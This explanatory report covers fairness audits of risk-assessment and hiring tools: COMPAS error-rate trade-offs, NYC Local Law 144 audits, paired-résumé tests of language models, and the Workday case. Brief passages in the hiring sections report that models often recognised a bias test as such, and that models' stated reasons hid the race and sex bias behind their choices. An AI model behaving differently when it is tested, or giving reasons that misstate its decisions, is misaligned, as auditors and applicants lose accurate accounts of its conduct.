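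A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. That group has more incorrect flags and fewer people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap the base rates can explain. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate in ProPublica's original file would have been 27.5 per cent. The gap would then have been about 17 points instead of 21. Most of the gap would therefore have appeared in any score that performed equally well for both groups on those two measures. The remaining 4 points came from the way COMPAS traded one kind of error for another. The split would differ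 somewhat if the calculation started from the white figures.

### The proofs and their exceptions

Chouldechova's result follows from the formula. If two groups have different base rates and a flag is equally reliable in both, no redesign of the score can make both the false positive rates and the false negative rates equal across the groups.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if no flag is ever wrong. It is also possible to equalise one error rate and let the other differ, but the other can then rise sharply. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward to 23.5 per cent, with flags still right 63 per cent of the time, the court would have to miss 62 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested, up from 28 per cent.

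Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. As Chouldechova summarises it, if a score is calibrated, the two groups cannot have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. The exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction. In the invented bail example, where the scores were perfectly calibrated, people who were not rearrested had an average score of 36 per cent in Group A and 26 per cent in Group B.

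People often shorten these results to "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible", which is wrong. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that one can require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision made from it. A small example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 30 |
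| Flagged and rearrested | 35 | 21 |
| Flagged and not rearrested | 10 | 14 |
| Score given to flagged people | 78% | 60% |
| Score given to everyone else | 27% | 14% |

Both groups have a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent. The scores are calibrated because they match the rearrest rates, which were 78 per cent for flagged people in Group A (35 of 45) and 60 per cent for those in Group B (21 of 35). The lower scores also match the rearrest rates of the people who received them. Any threshold between 27 and 60 per cent produces the same flags.

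Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removed the error gaps between groups from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. The method works only if the flagged people in each group are riskier than the threshold and the others are less risky. The inputs must be informative enough to meet this condition, which is harder when the threshold is very high or very low.

The method makes the score depend on group membership, so a court would have to accept race as an input. Equalizing error rates also generally requires some decisions that differ from those the most accurate predictions would give. Flagged defendants in one group still have a 78 per cent risk, compared with 60 per cent in the other. Northpointe's defenders object to this inequality, and a judge who saw only the flag would not know about it.

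### Which measure should count

The argument for calibration is that a judge must be able to interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race. If a score of 7 meant a 40 per cent risk for white defendants and a 60 per cent risk for Black defendants, a judge who treated all 7s alike would overlook that difference in risk.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are irrelevant to fairness. Long imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers can't measure height, so they exclude people with a long stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. More men are tall, so the false positive rate is higher for men. In Long's figures, the organisers turn away 50 per cent of the men who are short enough to go safely, against 20 per cent of such women. Yet a man and a woman with the same stride have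 the same chance of being too tall, and the organisers treat them alike.

To equalise those rates with the same predictor, the organisers would need a lower threshold for women, and would turn some women away while accepting equally risky men. A court would likewise have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long also considers a case where a high score brings a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money.

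Another weakness of false positive rates is that they can fall when police arrest more people with low scores. Suppose 100 people in a group are not rearrested, and a score had flagged 45 of them. The police then start arresting more people from that group for trivial matters, which adds 50 people with low scores, none of whom is flagged or rearrested. The false positive rate falls from 45 to 30 per cent, although the same 45 people are wrongly flagged and 50 more people have an arrest record.

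An unfair score can satisfy calibration just as easily. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 defendants, 50 with a 20 per cent risk of rearrest and 50 with a 70 per cent risk, and a court flags everyone who scores above 40 per cent. A developer who wants to keep the whole neighbourhood in jail can remove criminal history from the model and score people by address alone. Everyone then gets a score of 45 per cent. Since 45 of the 100 are rearrested, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the court now flags everyone, including the 50 low-risk people. The false positive rate rises from 27 to 100 per cent, so an auditor who looks at error rates would notice. Long claims only that calibration is necessary for fairness, and this example doesn't refute that. It does show that vendors are wrong to offer calibration as proof of fairness.

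Error rates matter because they show who bears the harm of mistaken flags. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged people receive a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag had meant 30 more days in jail in Broward, the Black defendants who were not rearrested would have served an average of 13.5 extra days, and the white defendants 7. They would have borne this burden even if every score was calibrated. Long would correctly answer that the judge can't know in advance who would not reoffend, but those defendants would still serve the extra days.

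A gap in false positive rates between groups is weak evidence that a model is faulty, but good evidence that its use harms one group more. The vendor can fix some faults by using better inputs. The court can also reduce the harm without changing the score, by changing how it treats the people the model flags. If they got a reminder before their hearing instead of a month in jail, the same gap would matter much less.

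### When the outcome is rare

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that flags for violence usually aren't right often enough to be worth arguing about, though the dispute over race assumes they are. In most American jurisdictions, only 2 to 5 per cent of people released before trial are arrested for a violent felony while they wait.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for violence. A tool flags 12 of those 30 (40 per cent) and 97 of the other 970 (10 per cent). Of the 109 people flagged, 12 would be arrested for violence, or about one in nine. If the court detained everyone flagged, it would jail about nine people for each violent offence it prevented.

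The tool's strength here is its likelihood ratio: the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, divided by its false positive rate. In this example it is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. The ratio and the base rate together determine the positive predictive value:

PPV = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − p)/p × 1/(likelihood ratio)]

| Base rate | Flags that are right, at a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed for half the flags to be right |
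|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 9 |
| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

Recalibrating the score doesn't make the tool any better at predicting who will be violent. It changes the number attached to each person, for example from "9 out of 10" to "11 per cent", but leaves them in the same order, so a threshold at the equivalent point flags the same people. The new number describes the risk more accurately and may well change how a judge reacts. Raising the threshold can make flags more reliable, but at a 3 per cent base rate it would have to be so high that the tool would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

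Validation studies often report only the AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, so they don't show how many flags are wrong when the outcome is rare. Pollanen calculates that at an AUC of 0.70, about 70 per cent of flags might be right if half the people have the outcome, but only about 10 per cent if 3 per cent of them do. A study of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence.

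Estimates of how often COMPAS correctly predicts violence depend heavily on the data file used. ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people flagged for violence were rearrested for it. Pollanen found 47 per cent using a smaller ProPublica file, in which 17.3 per cent of all people had a violent rearrest. Barenstein found that ProPublica's files on violence contain the same follow-up mistake as its main file, so the 17.3 and 47 per cent figures are probably both too high. Neither the 20 nor the 47 per cent estimate should be applied to a court where violence is much rarer.

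The base rate among all defendants may be higher than the records show, because the court has already detained the people it considered most dangerous. Pollanen argues that even doubling the rate from 3 to 6 per cent would leave the required ratio at about 16, well beyond what current tools achieve. The problem would matter more in a court that detains a large share of its defendants, because outcomes would be missing for many of them.

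Such a flag still has some value, because an 11 per cent risk is nearly four times the average in the example. That can justify a phone call or closer supervision, and Pollanen's argument doesn't rule out uses that leave people at liberty. But it is a poor basis for jail. There is no agreed legal minimum, but "more likely than not" would require a risk above 50 per cent. The American federal standard for detaining someone as dangerous is "clear and convincing evidence", which federal judges in one survey put at about 75 per cent.

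Heavy policing can make these flags even less reliable. Pollanen models a tool that counts ten warning signs, such as earlier arrests. Two groups have the same 3 per cent base rate of violence, and the tool catches the same share of violent people in each. But each sign appears in 15 per cent of the harmless people in one group and 35 per cent in the other, because the police stop the second group more often. Flags are right 64 per cent of the time in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. The model is highly simplified, and real tools' flags are right far less often than 64 per cent of the time, so only the direction of the effect is informative. In the model, neither rescaling the scores nor changing the threshold restores the information lost to heavier policing.

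### Equally accurate models that disagree

All the measures so far describe groups. A person flagged by the score may want to know whether an equally accurate model would also have flagged them.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses RisCanvi data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. RisCanvi is a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. The study counted people as reoffending if they returned to prison within five years to serve a new sentence. This label excludes arrests that never led to a conviction, but it still misses crimes that the police did not solve.

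In one study, 78 simple points-based models had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, but gave quite different weights to the same facts. All 78 still agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed on a given person 91 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

For about three people in ten, the label depended on which model the prison service happened to choose. That is less arbitrary than earlier studies found with COMPAS data, but the true figure could be higher. Singh and Castillo considered only one type of model, and kept only those that met their fairness limits and never raised a person's risk for making progress in prison.

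Their remedy is to give each person the lowest score from any of the 78 models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table shows results, in per cent, for 1,881 people released in 2019, 29 per cent of whom returned to prison.

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as in use | 71.5 | 5.2 | 84.3 |
| Single simple model (average of ten) | 64.6 | 43.0 | 17.0 |
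| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71.2 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy but misses 84 per cent of the people who return to prison. A tool that rated everyone low risk would have been 71 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone is almost useless as a measure here.

The lowest-score rule cut the false positive rate by about a third compared with a single model, but nearly doubled the share of reoffenders missed. Accuracy also improved, probably in part because the rule offset an imbalance in the training data. For 2015 to 2018, those data included only people who had returned to prison, because the others had not yet completed five years. ProPublica's file had the same imbalance by mistake. Singh and Castillo accepted it in training because it gave better predictions, and tested on a complete year. As a result, about 55 per cent of the training cases had returned to prison,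 almost twice the share in the test year, and the models flagged too many people. Any rule that lowers scores would correct some of that, so a prison service should compare this one with a single model at a higher threshold before adopting it.

There is also the practical difficulty that different people get their scores from different models. But each score still comes from one set of points that a lawyer can check, which makes it easier to challenge than an average of 78 models and easier to defend than a random choice among them.

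### What the auditor should report

ProPublica and Northpointe each published the measure that supported their case. An auditor can prevent this by putting both in the same table, along with the facts needed to interpret them:

- The four counts for each group, as in the Broward table, at every threshold the court uses. Anyone can calculate the base rate, both error rates and positive predictive value from them. Margins of error should accompany the rates.
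- The observed outcome at each score, by race, by sex and by the two combined where numbers allow.
- The exact outcome and follow-up period, with confirmation that the same period applies to everyone, and the share of records matched to the wrong person.
- The false positive rate each group would have if positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal, so that readers can see how much of a gap comes from the base rates.
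- A comparison with a model that uses inputs the developer left out, to check whether a calibrated score lumps low-risk people together with high-risk ones.
- Separate results for violence, stated as the number of people flagged for each one who is later arrested for it. "One flag in nine is right" is harder to misread than an AUC.
- The share of people whose label changes between equally accurate models. If the vendor won't allow this test, the report should say that nobody knows the figure.

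The auditor should also release the case-level data with names removed, if the law permits. ProPublica made its data public, so Chouldechova could test the company's reply and Barenstein could find the 998 people who did not belong in the file.

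## Auditing hiring tools

Auditors test a hiring tool either by comparing how often it selects people from each group in real use or by sending it pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. These methods can give different results for the same tool. A tool that doesn't use names but favors graduates of expensive universities may select few Black applicants and still pass the name test. A tool that lowers the scores of applicants with Black-sounding names fails that test, but its selection rates can be equal across groups if the firm's Black applicants are better qualified than its other applicants.

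### Comparing selection rates

A hiring tool's impact ratio is the lower of two groups' selection rates divided by the higher. If a tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. To pass, this tool would have had to shortlist at least 48 women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the rule is not the legal test for discrimination.

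One reason is that the ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. The last column below gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the tool favoured neither group.

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | Under 1% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Practically zero |

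The second employer fails the rule because of an almost meaningless difference. With ten applicants in each group and five men shortlisted, shortlisting three women instead of four lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. The third employer passes, although it shortlisted 800 fewer women than men and chance can't explain the difference. An auditor should therefore report the counts and a significance test alongside the ratio.

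The ratio also looks better when nearly everyone passes. If a first filter passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, even though the filter rejects women five times as often as men.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was one of the first American laws to require this kind of comparison. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry civil penalties, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* from DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits.

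For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability.

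The median is a poor cutoff for auditing employers who interview only a small share of applicants. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55 per cent of the higher group and 45 per cent of the lower group score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, which is the only ratio that would appear in the published audit. If the employer interviews the top 5 per cent of applicants, it interviews 6.3 per cent of the higher group and 3.7 per cent of the lower group, and the ratio drops to 0.60.

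In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but they published their data. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 54 per cent, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

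Some audits did not measure real results. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few applicants, and in one case the auditor used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the group with the highest selection rate also had a rate of 50 per cent, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 25 per cent and the ratio would be 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.5. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such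 limits for the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it counts the same missing people as members of several groups. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the missing people were assumed to have the same racial mix as the other applicants.

Few employers publish an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software falls under the law. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law, a situation that earlier researchers called "null compliance".

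In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its law on AI hiring tools, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit made 13 recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

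Selection rates can still reveal gaps that a name test would miss. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, after removing names and other personal details from the résumés. It counted scores at or above the median as selections. Across nine general language models, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Since no model saw a name, the gaps came from something else in the résumés. That could be a proxy for race or a real difference in qualifications, and selection rates alone can't distinguish the two.

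The researchers work for Eightfold, the vendor in the California class action, and report a ratio of 0.96 for its product. The product was also better than the general models at predicting who got an on-site interview, an offer or a job (an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best general model). If recruiters had seen the product's scores before making those decisions, the comparison would unfairly favour the product.

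### Sending paired résumés

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies the method to language models. It uses 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of candidates for each (24,024 pairs in total). The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model judged each candidate separately, with the same instruction and at the setting that makes its answers most repeatable.

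In the table, a positive gap means that the model approved more white-named candidates.

| Model | Release | Approved | Gap in points | Only white-named approved | Only Black-named approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
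| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
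| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs, and these pairs provide no information about bias. It approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The approval rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named candidates ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024).

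If the names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like the toss of a coin, and about 698 would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that even split:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in one test out of twenty and above 10.8 in one out of a thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186. Because the four pairs made for each advertisement are not fully independent, the researchers also resampled whole advertisements, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

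Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black-named candidates, and the other four showed no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak, because with fourteen tests one or two may look significant by chance. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers think developers' efforts to remove bias may have reversed it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

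GPT-3.5-turbo would easily pass the four-fifths rule. It approved about 92 per cent of white-named candidates and 90 per cent of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. A paired test of this size can almost certainly detect a small effect of a candidate's name, but the four-fifths rule detects only large differences.

A model with a gap close to zero may still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini approved one candidate and rejected the other in 1,775 pairs, 7 per cent of the total, and these decisions favoured each side almost equally. GPT-oss-120b approved so few people that more than two in five of its approvals went to a candidate whose twin it rejected. Some of these splits may be random variation in the model's answers, which an auditor can measure by sending the same résumé twice under the same name. The rejected applicant has a fair complaint whether the name or random variation caused the split.

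### Why paired tests disagree

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found strong bias in the opposite direction from most of those results. They tested three models that turn texts into lists of numbers, and counted the tenth of résumés most similar to each job description as selected. White names did significantly better in 85 per cent of their tests and Black names in 9 per cent. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 comparisons. These percentages measure how often the groups differed, not by how much.

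The type of model and the choice of names are two likely reasons for the disagreement. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly the ratio of the two populations in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used names that were equally common, Black names did better in 52 per cent of the tests and white names in 22 per cent. The first set is closer to what real applicants would experience, while the second separates race from how common a name is. An auditor who used only one set could report bias in either direction, depending on which set they chose.

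Realistic prompts can also reveal bias that a short test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and at first found almost no difference by race or sex. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points in yes-or-no answers. Asking for reasons before the answer removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. The bias always favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who read them wouldn't have noticed the bias.

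Studies from other countries give mixed results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and found that women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, a significant effect in four of five models. Telling the models to disregard gender made little difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42 per cent of the requests. Removing names would also leave other clues in place. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured nameless applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

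*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared surnames from India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant effect in four models. Individual scores could still differ widely. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under one surname and 78 under another, but the researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favored the protected groups while others favored the other surnames.

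When a model compares several résumés at once, their order can affect its choice. All four models in that study chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them chose it less than half the time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in five other models, which gave a small advantage to whoever came first. That advantage was about twice as large as the biggest effect of race in the same rankings, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. No fixed correction will work for every model, so an auditor has to show the model each set of résumés in several orders.

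Allowing ties can hide a model's preference, and forbidding them can create a false one. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models ranked candidates equal every time if their applications were identical except for race or a hobby. This doesn't show how the models treat applicants who differ in other ways. If an auditor forbids ties, the model has to pick someone, and its choice may depend on the order of the list. The models also called such a request a check for bias 89 per cent of the time when asked what it was for.

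Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed résumés of different quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and place in the list. The models then identified a bias test in only 2 per cent of their free answers. None of the 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage showed a significant effect of race. For hiring, the results rule out an average penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. This is good evidence that some recent models treat names almost equally under a simple prompt. It doesn't contradict the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because their tests used older models and added company details.

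In the same study, rephrasing the instruction changed the result by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale when names were compared on the same applications. In a smaller sample, the change had appeared to be 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications. An auditor who tests only a subset of pairs has to check that each group still has the same résumés.

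It also helps to include a résumé without a name as a control. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named résumés above the nameless version and others scored them below it, so a gap between two names can mean a bonus for one group or a penalty for the other. Yashwant and colleagues also included neutral résumés when they tested a ranking system. The share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist was acceptable for every group, but a measure of movement in the ranking gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings concerned the neutral résumés, so it can't have come from how the system treated a group.

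The most relevant test for an employer uses its own job advertisements, instructions and answer format, because results from another set-up may not apply to the employer's. The auditor also has to record the model's version, since a vendor can replace the model later.

### Fair scores that are not valid

An audit of fairness alone doesn't measure whether a tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would pass a large enough selection-rate audit and show no systematic gap in a paired test.

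Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. They started with a résumé that met all of a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A valid screener should pick the better candidate every time. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose résumés differed in wording and in signs of race and sex. A valid screener should rate these candidates as equal.

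The table shows how often some of the models picked the better candidate. Each range covers résumés written by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most errors were ties, and only a few were choices of the weaker candidate. On real résumés from an online forum, Llama-3.3-70B correctly called 98 per cent of the equal pairs a tie, but picked the better candidate in only 43 per cent of the unequal pairs. The first figure makes the model look very fair, but it mostly failed to detect differences of any kind, including the ones that matter. Newer models probably do better, but employers can't assume that they do.

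The form of the answer also has a large effect. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score for it fell from 72 to 60 out of 100. When asked for a yes or no, the same model still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Many paired tests, including *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use yes-or-no answers, so they may also miss small effects of a name on the score.

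Validity can also differ between groups. Castleman and colleagues found that when the equal pairs contained explicit signs of race and sex, such as an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred white men in 14 per cent of cases and other candidates in 24 per cent on average. When models had to choose, they usually chose women and Black candidates more often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

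These tests use qualifications listed in job advertisements, and nobody has shown that every one of those qualifications predicts good work. An employer still needs to compare scores with the later performance of the people it hires.

### When many employers use one vendor

An audit under Local Law 144 may combine data from all the employers that use a tool. Suppose a large employer shortlists 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and a small one with a different threshold shortlists 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.5. In the combined data, the rates are 50 per cent for men and 46 per cent for women, so the small employer can publish a ratio of 0.92.

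Readers often can't tell when this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits that different employers had posted, and concluded that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools probably contained results from the same analyses. The law allows employers to share an audit, and these employers may have had good reason to do so. But an applicant who reads one of these reports learns little about how that employer uses the tool. The vendor should give each customer its own figures, and the customer should publish how many of its own applicants are in the data.

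A shared tool can also lead every employer to reject the same people. Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer shortlists 20. If the employers judge independently, about 11 people get no interview. If all ten use one ranking, the same 20 people get every interview and the other 80 get none. Each employer's selection rate is 20 per cent in both cases, so no single employer's audit would reveal the difference.

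Real employers fall between these extremes because they advertise different jobs and set different thresholds. Employers with different vendors may still get effectively the same ranking of applicants if the vendors build on the same language model. Measuring the overlap requires data from several employers, which in practice only the vendor, a regulator or a court would have.

### The Workday case and US law

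The most important court case on this question concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him because its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

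In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, so a vendor could be liable as well as its customers. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

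These rulings concern which claims may proceed, and none finds that the software discriminated. A series of rejections can't show discrimination without the rejection rates for other applicants. The case could eventually give outsiders that evidence, because the plaintiffs can request data covering many employers.

The claims depend on disparate impact, a doctrine under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. An employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if nobody intended it. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, usually with selection rates. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business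 as well.

Age claims are harder to win, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age law, though their decisions don't bind courts in California.

A paired test produces evidence closer to disparate treatment, or treating a person worse because of race or sex. The Supreme Court confirmed in June 2025 that Title VII protects white and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else. The gaps in favour of Black and female names in recent models are therefore a legal risk for employers too.

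The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and the EEOC then moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The executive order couldn't repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. Some states have adopted new restrictions. California's rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating.

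Employers therefore still have a legal reason to test validity. An employer whose tool has a low impact ratio will need evidence that the scores relate to the job, which an audit under Local Law 144 doesn't provide.

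## Testing how judges and recruiters use the output

The software produces a score, but a judge or recruiter usually makes the decision. A biased score does little harm unless judges follow it. A score with no gap between groups can still lead to unequal decisions if judges override it more often for one group.

In an invented example, a pretrial score recommends release without money bail for 80 of 100 people in each of two groups. Judges set bail for the other 20 in each group and for some of the people the score recommended releasing.

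| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended for release | 80 | 80 |
| Judge sets bail anyway | 8 | 24 |
| Released without bail | 72 | 56 |

An audit of the score would find no gap, but the decisions have a gap of 16 percentage points. Overrides can also close a gap. If the score had recommended too few people in Group B for release, say 60, judges who noticed the error could have released another 20. The auditor therefore needs both the recommendation and the final decision in every case.

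### Kentucky's reform and how it faded

Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976. By 2011 its score was based on twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points, and judges heard only whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider that level, and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that in the months before the law, 90 per cent of cases fell into those two levels, but judges released only 32 per cent of the defendants in them without money bail.

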